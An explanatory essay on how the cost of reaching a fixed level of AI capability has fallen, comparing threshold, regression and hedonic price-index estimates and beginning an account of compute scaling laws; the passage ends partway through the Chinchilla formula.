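# The falling cost of AI capability and what drives it: compute, data, algorithms and systems

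## What a fixed level of capability costs, and the four things that change it

The falling cost of AI capability means that reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money over time. Image recognition is an early example. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers grade a program on the share it labels correctly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

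They give two reasons for the fall in cost. The amount of arithmetic chips could do per dollar roughly doubled every two years, and every nine months better training methods halved the amount needed. Over four years, better chips would cut the cost by a factor of 4 and better methods by a factor of about 40, or about 160 together. The cost actually fell by a factor of over 200, so the two trends come fairly close, though both are averages over a decade or more and may not have held in those four years.

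OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By January 2026 nanochat, an open-source training project, could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours on eight newer chips, for about $73, according to figures that Willison (2026) quotes. The hourly price of a chip fell from $8 to about $3 in that time. The rest of the saving came from using about 24 chip-hours instead of 5,376, partly because each new chip does more in an hour and partly because the methods improved.

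Published estimates of the yearly fall in the cost of a fixed level of AI capability range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold. Much of that spread arises because people measure different things under the same name.

### The vocabulary

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. During training, the developer feeds the model text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, known generally as compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out in *How persistent is the inference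 cost burden?* that a developer can spread the cost of training over every later use but pays for inference each time.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which is a quantitative measure such as the loss, from capability, which is what a model can do in the world. Performance tends to improve smoothly, while a capability may appear abruptly. Most cost studies use a benchmark score as a proxy for capability, because tracking a price over time requires a fixed standard. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

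The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, or parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it, while the developer of a closed model only sells access. This difference affects how closely a model's price reflects the cost of running it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, expect open-weight models to sell for little more than the cost of the hardware time they use, since any seller who charges a large markup can be undercut by another offering the same model.

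### Four costs that are easy to confuse

The ImageNet figure is the cost of training a model to a given level of capability. The developer pays this cost, and customers who use the finished model bear it only indirectly.

The price per token is what a provider charges for a unit of text. On 23 September 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek listed its V4 Pro model at a peak rate of $1.32 per million tokens read and $3.96 per million written, the rates that *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) uses for its accounts. Analysts often combine two such rates into one by assuming three tokens read for each token written, which here gives $1.98 per million. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, argue that this ratio suits little besides chat. They use 20 to 1 for answering questions from retrieved documents, and 1 to 5 for problems on which the model writes out long reasoning. At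 DeepSeek's rates, those ratios give $1.45 and $3.52. The combined price per token can therefore differ by a factor of 2.4 between uses, even when the listed rates are the same.

The amount of meaning in a token also varies. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) reports that the same content takes up to 7.65 times more tokens in Tamil than in English.

The cost per solved task is what a buyer spends, on average, to get one correct result. It is the closest of the four to what most customers care about, and it can rise while the price per token falls.

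The last cost is that of using the best system available. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its capabilities index in November 2026. A customer who always uses the best system gets a better product each year and may well pay more for it, while last year's level of performance gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues find both trends in the same data.

### The cost of a solved task

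Three quantities determine what a solved task costs:

**cost per solved task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate**

The division comes from *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025). If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, a buyer needs 1/R attempts on average to get one success, so the expected cost is C/R. A model that succeeds one time in four at 10 cents a try costs 40 cents per solved task. If a model never succeeds, R is zero and the cost is infinite, however much tokens are discounted. Gao and colleagues split C into price and token count, which gives the three-part form.

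"Price times tokens" is shorthand for a sum, because providers charge different rates for different kinds of token. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on media post-production work, sorts the tokens of each attempt into five kinds: fresh input, input read from a cache of text the provider has already processed, input written to that cache, visible output, and reasoning output. Reasoning output is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. The customer may never read it, but it costs as much per token as the answer.

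Suppose a provider charges $4 per million tokens for a model that uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each attempt costs 4 cents, so a solved task costs 8 cents on average. The provider then releases a successor at $2 per million tokens, but it reasons at greater length and uses 30,000 tokens per attempt. Each attempt now costs 6 cents. If the successor also succeeds half the time, a solved task costs 12 cents, which is 50% more than before even though the token price has halved. To match the old cost per solved task, the successor must succeed 75% of the time. If the old model had succeeded on more than two thirds of attempts, the successor could not match its cost per solved task even by succeeding every time.

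Long reasoning therefore saves money on hard tasks but wastes it on easy ones, and Erol and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. On two-digit addition, where all the models did well, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 350 times as much per problem as the small GPT-4o mini. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, o1 was the cheaper choice. When a human expert could take over wherever that was cheaper, o1 lowered the expected cost per problem to $2.85, while GPT-4o mini lowered it only to $14.67.

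The formula makes unreliable models look better than most buyers would find them. It assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer at no cost, which is roughly true of software that comes with automatic tests but plainly false of legal advice. It also assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely. A model that always solves half the questions in a benchmark and never solves the rest scores 50%, so dividing by the score gives two attempts per solved task. In fact, the model needs only one attempt at each question it can solve, and more attempts will not help with the rest. Erol and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the ratio for each question, with the expert's fee as a ceiling. Gao and colleagues divide by accuracy over a whole test suite, which is simpler to measure but hides the difference between questions the model can solve and those it cannot.

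### The four drivers

Compute can change every term. Cheaper arithmetic lowers both the price per token and the cost of training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI-chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. A larger training run can raise the success rate, but often raises the price per token too, because a bigger model does more arithmetic for each token. Developers have mostly spent their savings on larger training runs. The compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. More compute at inference allows more tokens per attempt, which may also raise the success rate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes compute scaling as the key to AI progress, meaning progress in what models can do. It does not follow that compute is also the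 main reason a fixed capability got cheaper.

Better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute. The price per token can fall because a smaller or more efficient model matches the old score, or a model can learn to reason more briefly and use fewer tokens. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithmic progress" for technical gains other than hardware, including better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An estimate of algorithmic progress may therefore include a good deal of improvement from data.

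The formula has no separate term for data. Cleaner, more relevant or more plentiful training text either raises the success rate of a model of a given size or lets a smaller model match a larger one, which lowers the price per token. Developers have long used extra data to improve results. The *2022 AI Index Report*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that the leading systems on nine of its ten benchmarks had trained on extra data.

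"Better systems" can mean two things, which need separate arguments. One is serving engineering, which means running a given model with less hardware time, for instance by batching, where a chip works on many customers' requests together. *Token-as-a-Utility* reports that the cost of an output token varies by a factor of 10 to 48 depending on how full the batch is. Serving engineering lowers the price per token, ideally without changing the success rate, but some shortcuts do reduce it. Gao and colleagues compared 19 commercial offerings of one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, whose prices differed by a factor of 3.3. The versions that stored numbers at lower precision scored 9 points worse on the 2025 AIME problems.

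A compound system combines several model calls, retrieval, tools or checks to do one task. The software that coordinates these steps around the model is called the harness. Compound systems are built to raise the success rate, but they usually use more tokens per attempt. At a fixed price per token, the cost per solved task falls only if the success rate rises by a larger factor than the number of tokens. A compound system can also lower the average price per token by sending the easy parts of a job to a cheaper model.

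Prices can also fall without a change in any of the four, because the formula uses what sellers charge and sellers can cut their margins. Zhu (2026) warns in *The Price of Intelligence* that subsidised and strategic pricing may leave list prices far from cost. The public record also leaves out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

### Reading the rates

Zhu's main estimate is that the price per token, at constant quality, fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A log rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a price. If a price falls at a log rate of r, it is divided by e^r each year. A rate of 0.51 therefore divides the price by 1.67, which is a fall of 40% (1 − 1/1.67), not 51%. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks falls by a factor of about 13 a year, which is a log rate of 2.56 (the natural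 logarithm of 13).

| Log rate per year | Times cheaper per year | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.07 | 7% | 10 years |
| 0.40 | 1.49 | 33% | 21 months |
| 0.51 | 1.67 | 40% | 16 months |
| 2.20 | 9 | 89% | 3.8 months |
| 2.56 | 13 | 92% | 3.2 months |
| 6.80 | 900 | 99.9% | 1.2 months |

Percentages are a poor guide when costs fall fast, because declines of 92% and 99.9% look similar but differ by a factor of about 70. Logs are also convenient because they add where factors multiply. In the example of the long-winded successor, halving the token price contributes −0.69 to the natural log of the cost and tripling the tokens contributes +1.10. The sum is +0.41, which corresponds to the same 50% increase.

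An annual rate also depends heavily on where the series starts. According to the software news site InfoQ (2022), the AI Index found that the cost of training an ImageNet model had fallen by a factor of 223 since 2017, an average factor of 3.9 a year over four years. The same edition gives a fall of 63.6% since 2018 for training an image classification system, an average factor of only 1.4 a year over three years. If both figures describe the same test, the cost fell about 80-fold in the first year and less than 3-fold in the next three. The trends that Pilz and colleagues describe are too slow for chips and methods to have improved 80-fold in a year. More likely, few people had tried to train such a model cheaply before 2018.

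## How fast the price falls: three ways of measuring it

Researchers have measured the fall in price in three ways. Some pick a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Others fit an equation that predicts the cost of running a whole benchmark from the score and the date. A third group builds a price index over every model on sale, as economists do for computers. Their estimates range from prices falling by a factor of about 1.4 a year to a factor of 900, although nobody disputes the underlying prices, which sellers publish.

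### The cheapest model that reaches a threshold

In the threshold method, researchers choose a benchmark and a score on it. For each date, they record the price of the cheapest model on sale that reaches the score. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. The slope of the line is the yearly rate of decline.

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., Epoch AI, 2025) tracks the price of reaching score thresholds on six benchmarks over about three years. One series starts with OpenAI's GPT-3, which scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 by September 2022. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed the threshold for this series at $2. The paper's fitted line falls from about $60 to $2.50 between November 2021 and March 2023, a factor of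 about 12 a year.

The price fell from $60 to $20 without a better model, so the drop may be due as much to OpenAI's pricing as to engineering. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, scored 68%, but the method counts it only as a cheaper way to score 43.9% and leaves out the extra 24 points the buyer gets.

Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the threshold. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions got 40 times cheaper each year. They warn that the fastest drops came in the latest year of their data and may not persist. Annualising a short drop can also exaggerate the top of the range. If a new model reaches a threshold at a quarter of the price three months after the last one did, the annualised rate is 256 times (4 × 4 × 4 × 4), even if the price stays the same for the next nine months. A rate of 900 describes a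 burst, so I would not extrapolate it over several years.

A more basic problem is that they tracked the price per token, which leaves out how many tokens a model uses. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a per-token series overstates the fall in what buyers pay when newer models write more. It can also understate the fall when newer models write less. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27%, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The token count fell by a factor of more than 8 but the cost by a factor of only about 3, so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

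### The same method applied to the cost of a task

Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, keep the threshold but measure the cost of getting the questions answered instead of the price per token. Their headline estimate is that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, 53% of the cost remains after one quarter and about 8% after four, which gives the figure of 13 times a year.

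*Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Pplware's Portuguese account of the report, lists the five benchmarks as practice papers for the AIME, the first three tiers of FrontierMath, chess puzzles, Mystery Game Puzzles, and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Emberson and Roodman look for the cheapest way to reach each score at each date. According to Zhu, they search across different models, different reasoning settings of the same model, and different limits on how many tokens the model may write. A strong model with a low token limit is sometimes cheaper than a weak model that writes at length.

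*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that a model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of 30 cents a question. This score is adjusted for guessing and corresponds to 81.25% of answers correct. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats the example beside the 13-fold average, so readers could easily take one as an illustration of the other. But the example is much more extreme, since a 725-fold fall in 18 months is about 80-fold a year.

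The rate of decline varies around this average by subject and by how long ago a model first reached the score. Pplware reports that the cost falls by 39% to 43% a quarter for the games and 50% to 52% for mathematics, or by factors of roughly 7 to 9 and 16 to 19 a year. On average across the five benchmarks, the cost falls by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a level of performance is new and by 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. This slowdown is clear on three of the five benchmarks.

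So the 13-fold figure depends on the mix of new and old performance levels in the data. A company waiting for today's best performance to become affordable can expect a much faster fall at first, while one that already buys two-year-old performance can expect something nearer 5-fold. The early fall may be faster because the first developer to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up, an explanation that Emberson and Roodman offer but do not test. If so, part of the early fall is the loss of that markup, and the cost of producing the answers falls more slowly than the price.

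The report also compares AI with earlier technologies. DNA sequencing got 1.84 times cheaper a year between 2001 and 2025, computing 1.51 times between 1940 and 2001, and lithium-ion batteries 1.16 times between 1991 and 2024. The claim that AI's price is falling "four times faster" than that of DNA sequencing compares log rates, 2.56 for a 13-fold yearly fall and 0.61 for a 1.84-fold fall. Emberson and Roodman concede that the comparison is loose, because the other series follow market prices of fairly uniform products, while theirs combines many changing services. The AI series is also very short. Roodman and Bye describe the past five years, but the benchmark data begin in 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains that the earlier part is extrapolated from the later trend and outside research.

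Another weakness of any threshold study is that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, which Emberson and Roodman call benchmaxxing. A small model drilled on exam-style science questions can pass the GPQA threshold very cheaply without being much use to a chemist, and the method then records a price fall that does not benefit the chemist. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, an opinion piece on the report, argues that benchmaxxing cannot explain the whole decline. That seems right for a fall of this size, but it gives no estimate of how much of the decline to discount.

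The method also assumes that buyers switch to the cheapest adequate model the day it appears. Real customers have contracts and software tuned to one model's behavior, so they switch late or never, and their bills fall more slowly than the threshold series. Emberson and Roodman say the exact numbers are unreliable because there are only three years of data and several reasonable ways to average them, but they regard a very fast fall as indisputable.

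### A regression on the cost of a whole benchmark

A threshold study uses only the few models that were the cheapest at some date. To use more of the data, Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run each model through a benchmark once. They multiplied the number of tokens the model used, from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price any seller charged for it. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and come from old copies of the price pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices. Each model got another data point whenever its price changed, so GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models.

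They then fitted this equation separately for each benchmark:

**ln(cost of running the benchmark) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × date**

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near the top, where progress is hardest. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the logit, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. The coefficient b₁ measures how much more it costs to score higher at a given date, and b₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. For GPQA Diamond, b₂ is about −1.67, so the cost of reaching the same score falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

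Their main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier. They exclude a model if an earlier one scored higher and cost less, reasoning that nobody choosing on price and score would buy it. In the table, AIME means a set of practice papers for that competition, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of software-engineering tasks. A factor below 1 means the cost rose.

| Benchmark | Times cheaper per year, frontier models (90% interval) | Times cheaper per year, all models (90% interval) | Data points on the frontier |
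|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) | 53 |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) | 13 |

The software estimate of 4.7 should carry almost no weight, because it rests on 13 data points and its interval runs from a 30% reduction in value for money to a 32-fold improvement. This is unfortunate, because writing software is closer to paid work than answering exam questions is. The GPQA and AIME results are more reliable, but their intervals overlap a good deal, so the data do not clearly show that the price fell faster for mathematics than for science.

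Frontier models got cheaper faster than models in general. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers optimise other models for other things, such as speed or abilities that these benchmarks do not test. The filter also contributes, because an early model has few predecessors that could exclude it, while a later one stays in the sample only if it is cheap for its score or sets a record. This removes poor-value models mostly from the later part of the sample, which steepens the slope. The frontier rate is therefore acceptable for measuring what a careful buyer could get, but it is a poor guide to the average product.

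The equation also assumes one rate of decline for every score. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues sorted the models into bands by GPQA score and repeated the estimate with the cheapest models in each. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and only 1.7 in the lowest. They could not fit a good trend in the 40% to 60% band because prices there dropped abruptly, probably through competition. The single figure of 5.3 is therefore an average over very different rates of decline.

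This matches Emberson and Roodman's finding that prices fall fastest for newly reached levels of performance. But the highest scores are also the most recently reached, so it is hard to tell whether their prices fall quickly because the scores are new or because high scores leave more room for technical savings. If newness is the cause, the decline will slow as the band where prices now fall fastest ages. Otherwise, it need not slow. Gundlach and colleagues have only 20 months of price data, which is not enough to separate the two explanations.

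They give three reasons why their range, roughly 5 to 12 times a year, is so far below 900. They count tokens, so a model that is cheap per token but uses many tokens doesn't look cheaper than it is. They start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually rapid early phase. And they use almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Cottier and colleagues, so one remarkable release has less influence. They also compare their results with the cost-of-pass estimates of Erol and colleagues, who found falls of 3.2 times a year on the 2024 AIME and 24.5 times on MATH 500, an easier set of mathematics problems.

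Some of the data handling tilts the estimates towards a faster decline. Gundlach and colleagues usually left out price increases, because these tended to mean that a cheap seller had stopped offering an old model. This is reasonable for tracking technical progress, but customers who still depended on the old model did pay more. The equation also treats every data point as independent, although some models appear several times at different prices, so the true intervals are probably somewhat wider than those in the table.

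### A price index over every model on sale

Official statisticians face the same problem with any product that keeps improving. The simplest solution is a matched-model index, which tracks each item's price from month to month and averages the changes. This works well for milk, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics also uses it for software in the consumer price index, without further adjusting for quality.

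A matched-model index misses most of the fall in the price of AI capability. Sellers rarely change a model's price after launch, and instead release a better model at a similar price. The index first includes a new model in its second month, when there are two prices to compare, so it never captures the improvement that came with the launch. Zhu found that a matched-model index fell by only about 7% a year (a log rate of 0.07) between January 2025 and July 2026.

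Zhu's alternative is a hedonic index, which prices a product by its qualities. Economists have long used such indices for computers, where the qualities were things like clock speed and memory. The equation is:

**ln(price per token) = a + b × capability + month effect**

The coefficient b is how much more sellers charge for extra capability. The month effect is the general level of prices after accounting for capability, and the index is built from its changes. Suppose the average model on sale costs the same in March as in February but is more capable. The month effect is then lower in March, so the index falls.

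b changed over the period, so Zhu fits the equation to 13 months at a time, keeps only the change in the final month, shifts the window forward by a month, and joins these monthly changes together. On the best estimates of capability, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times as much in the last.

No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu used a technique from educational testing to combine 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into a single capability estimate for each of 782 models. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply its scores separate strong models from weak ones. Zhu fits the difficulties, discriminations and capabilities together to best explain all the scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models link the benchmarks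 they were tested on. The main results use 496 models with both a price and a capability estimate.

The resulting index fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89, or 10% to 59%. The decline came entirely from rising capability, valued at what sellers charged for it, which lowered the index by 0.58 a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, offsetting part of that fall.

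The fall came in jumps, with half of it in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February. Two small models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, entered in September, and GPT-5 nano alone accounted for 43% of that month's movement. Starting the series a month later excludes the February drop and lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

The index stopped falling after December 2025. From January to July 2026 it had a net rise of 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. That interval allows for a slow decline, but it excludes the fall of about 0.30 that seven months at the average rate of 0.51 a year would have produced, so the decline did slow by this measure. It is hard to say whether it will speed up again, because two months accounted for most of the decline in 2025.

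An earlier version of Zhu's paper gave a rate of 0.73 because its data ran to August 2026. For that month alone, Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and the set of listings changed almost completely. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median change was zero. In the November 2026 revision, Zhu therefore treats the August drop as a result of the change of source and ends the data in July.

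### What the index owes to its benchmarks

Zhu's capability numbers are estimates, and the rate at which prices fall depends on how the analysis treats their error. Taking each best estimate as exact gives 0.89 a year. A standard correction, which pulls the least certain estimates towards the average for models that entered the data in the same month, gives 0.75. The headline figure of 0.51 comes from drawing twenty random capability values for each model from the range that fits its scores. Because the draws ignore prices, they weaken the link between capability and price and so reduce the measured fall. Zhu committed to this treatment before running the analysis, and does not claim to know which of the three figures is correct.

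The benchmarks are a bigger worry. Ten of them serve as anchors, which tie the scores of older models to those of newer ones. Zhu found that models from different years with the same estimated capability performed differently on six of the nine anchors that could be tested. Contamination would produce this pattern, because if a benchmark's questions have leaked into the training text, newer models will do better on it than their general ability warrants. But models from different years also differ in other ways, so the result suggests contamination without proving it.

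Zhu then removed the six suspect anchors and recalculated everything. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales. But the rate of decline dropped from 0.89 to 0.38 on the best estimates, and from 0.75 to 0.35 with the standard correction. The headline rate dropped from 0.51 to 0.34, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

This happens because the index depends on the distances between models, not just their order. In a typical window, the best estimates with all ten anchors imply that a model one standard deviation more capable than another costs 2.7 times as much. Without the six, it costs 1.6 times as much. The average model on sale gained about one and a half standard deviations over the period either way, but without those anchors each standard deviation raises the price by less, so the same gain translates into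 a smaller fall in the index.

People often defend a capability scale by showing that it ranks models in the same order as another scale. That is enough to decide which model is best, but it is little help in measuring how fast the price of capability is falling, which in Zhu's paper depends on the distances between scores. The regression by Gundlach and colleagues also depends on these distances, through its logit, and they do not report a comparable test.

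Whichever anchors it uses, Zhu's index misses discounts, because it relies on list prices, and it gives a rarely used model the same weight as one that handles a large share of the traffic. Zhu could check the effect of weighting by usage for only 56 models, using 2025 records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many providers. The quality-adjusted price of that group fell at a log rate of 1.94 a year without weights and 3.07 with them, or about 7-fold and 22-fold a year. The group is small and unrepresentative, and the method differs from the one behind the headline figure, but the result suggests that the models people use most got cheaper much faster than the catalogue as a whole.

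### Zhu's attempt at a price per completed task

All of these index figures are per token. Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The attempt failed, and Zhu withdrew the first version's result in the revised paper.

Three ways of calculating the index gave a rise of 0.31 a year, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, each over somewhat different months. Every interval included zero. Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. Two thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count. If a provider made a model more concise after release, the data would not show it.

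Zhu explicitly rejects reading this as evidence against Emberson and Roodman, although one paper finds a 13-fold yearly fall in task costs and the other finds no reliable fall. The per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier between April 2025 and July 2026. With most of the models that would account for the decline missing, the data can't show whether it happened.

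### Why the answers differ

The table applies each method to an invented market. In the first year, the market has two models. One scores 50% on a benchmark and costs $1 to run through it, and the other scores 80% and costs $10. A year later, both are still on sale at the same prices, alongside two new models, one that scores 80% for $1 and one that scores 90% for $10. Where a method needs a measure of capability, the table uses the logit of the score.

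| Method | Times cheaper after one year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest model that scores at least 50% | 1 |
| Cheapest model that scores at least 80% | 10 |
| Regression on frontier models, each counted once at launch | 8.6 |
| Hedonic index over all models on sale | 1.9 |
| Matched-model index | 1 |

All five numbers are correct. The buyer who needs 80% saves nine tenths by switching, while the buyer who needs 50% saves nothing. The regression comes out high because it counts each model only at launch. The hedonic index comes out low because the old $10 model is still on the list in the second year and counts as much as the $1 model that matches it, even though buyers no longer have a reason to choose it. The matched-model index shows no change because no model's price changed.

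The published estimates answer different questions in much the same way:

| Method | Question it answers | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, price per token (Cottier and colleagues) | How fast does the token price of the cheapest adequate model fall? | 9 to 900, depending on the threshold |
| Threshold, cost of a task (Emberson and Roodman) | How fast can a buyer who always switches cut the cost of a given score? | About 13 on average, from about 75 for new levels to 5 after two years |
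| Regression (Gundlach and colleagues) | How fast does a typical frontier model get cheaper to run at a given score? | About 5 to 12, or 1.7 to 31 by score band |
| Hedonic index (Zhu) | How fast do list prices fall across the whole catalogue, at constant capability? | 1.4 to 2.4 |

The threshold and regression figures are the relevant ones for deciding whether a task will soon be affordable. For scores that models have already reached, I would plan on prices falling by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. A statistician who wants to convert spending on AI into a quantity of AI services needs something like Zhu's index, preferably weighted by use.

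The choice of method does not explain the whole gap, though. Zhu also followed the cheapest models in the same price data, which is close to what the threshold studies do. Among models more capable than the median model of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell at a log rate of 0.46 a year, or a factor of 1.6. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell at 0.84, or a factor of 2.3, though that figure varies widely with the error in capability. Both factors are far smaller than 9 or 900.

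Part of the difference must come from the levels that Zhu chose. A model in the middle of the market in January 2025 was not setting records, and Emberson and Roodman's results suggest that prices at such levels had already gone through their steepest fall. Zhu also measures these rates only from January 2025, so they leave out any price changes in 2023 and 2024. Finally, it is harder for a small specialised model to reach a score averaged over dozens of benchmarks than a score on one exam, so fewer cheap models qualify. Nobody has yet measured how much each of these contributes. Zhu recommends that the next attempt record token counts every month, so that a broad index can follow the cost of finished work as well as the price of text.

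## The case for compute: scaling laws and larger training runs

Advocates of compute hold that AI improves mainly because developers use more of it, and that the improvement is regular enough to forecast. In the classic statement of this view, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton argues that researchers work as if their supply of compute were fixed. Over a single project it nearly is, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a longer period, compute gets so much cheaper that general methods that can use more of it perform better.

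Sutton's evidence comes from the history of AI. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and simple shapes. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute they get.

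The gains came from new methods as well as compute. Self-play and statistical speech recognition beat hand-built programs because extra compute kept improving them after those programs had levelled off. Sutton's essay is therefore good advice on which algorithms to prefer, but it doesn't separate an algorithm's contribution from that of the compute it uses. Sutton also gives no numbers, so his argument can't be used to predict how much ten times more compute would improve results.

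Scaling laws provide those numbers and are the main reason language model developers take the compute view seriously. Epoch AI writes on its trends dashboard that the story of AI progress is "dominated by scale", meaning compute, power and data together.

### The first scaling laws for language models

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers measured each model's loss on text it had not seen.

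The loss followed a power law in each resource, as long as the other resources were plentiful. In a power law, each doubling of the input changes the output by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6%, and doubling the compute, if it was used well, by about 3%. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude and had not begun to flatten at the upper end, though Kaplan and colleagues note that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

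The network's shape hardly mattered by comparison. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This supports Sutton's view, since researchers could have put a lot of effort into choosing that shape and gained little. But Kaplan and colleagues mostly varied the proportions of one architecture, so the result is weak evidence about whether a different architecture would do better.

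A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more training data. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also involves working backwards through the network to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes a total compute C of about

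**C ≈ 6ND**

For a given compute budget C, doubling the size of the model halves the amount of text it can train on. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best amount of data in proportion to C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. They recommended training very large models and stopping long before the loss stopped falling.

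Developers did roughly that. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly fewer tokens, or half a token per parameter.

### Chinchilla's three estimates

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too large for the compute used to train them. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

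"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used training curves for one estimate of how the best model size grows with compute. Models in a range of sizes were each trained for four different lengths of time, the longest being 16 times the shortest. The size of the model with the lowest loss was then recorded at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

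"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also estimated the best model size by fixing the compute budget in advance. For each of nine budgets, between 6×10¹⁸ and 3×10²¹ FLOP, the researchers trained models of many sizes, giving the larger ones less text so that every run used the same amount of compute. At each budget, the final loss fell as models got larger, then rose again. The smallest models were too small to learn much from the text, and the largest saw too little of it. The model size with the lowest loss grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

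The last estimate fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

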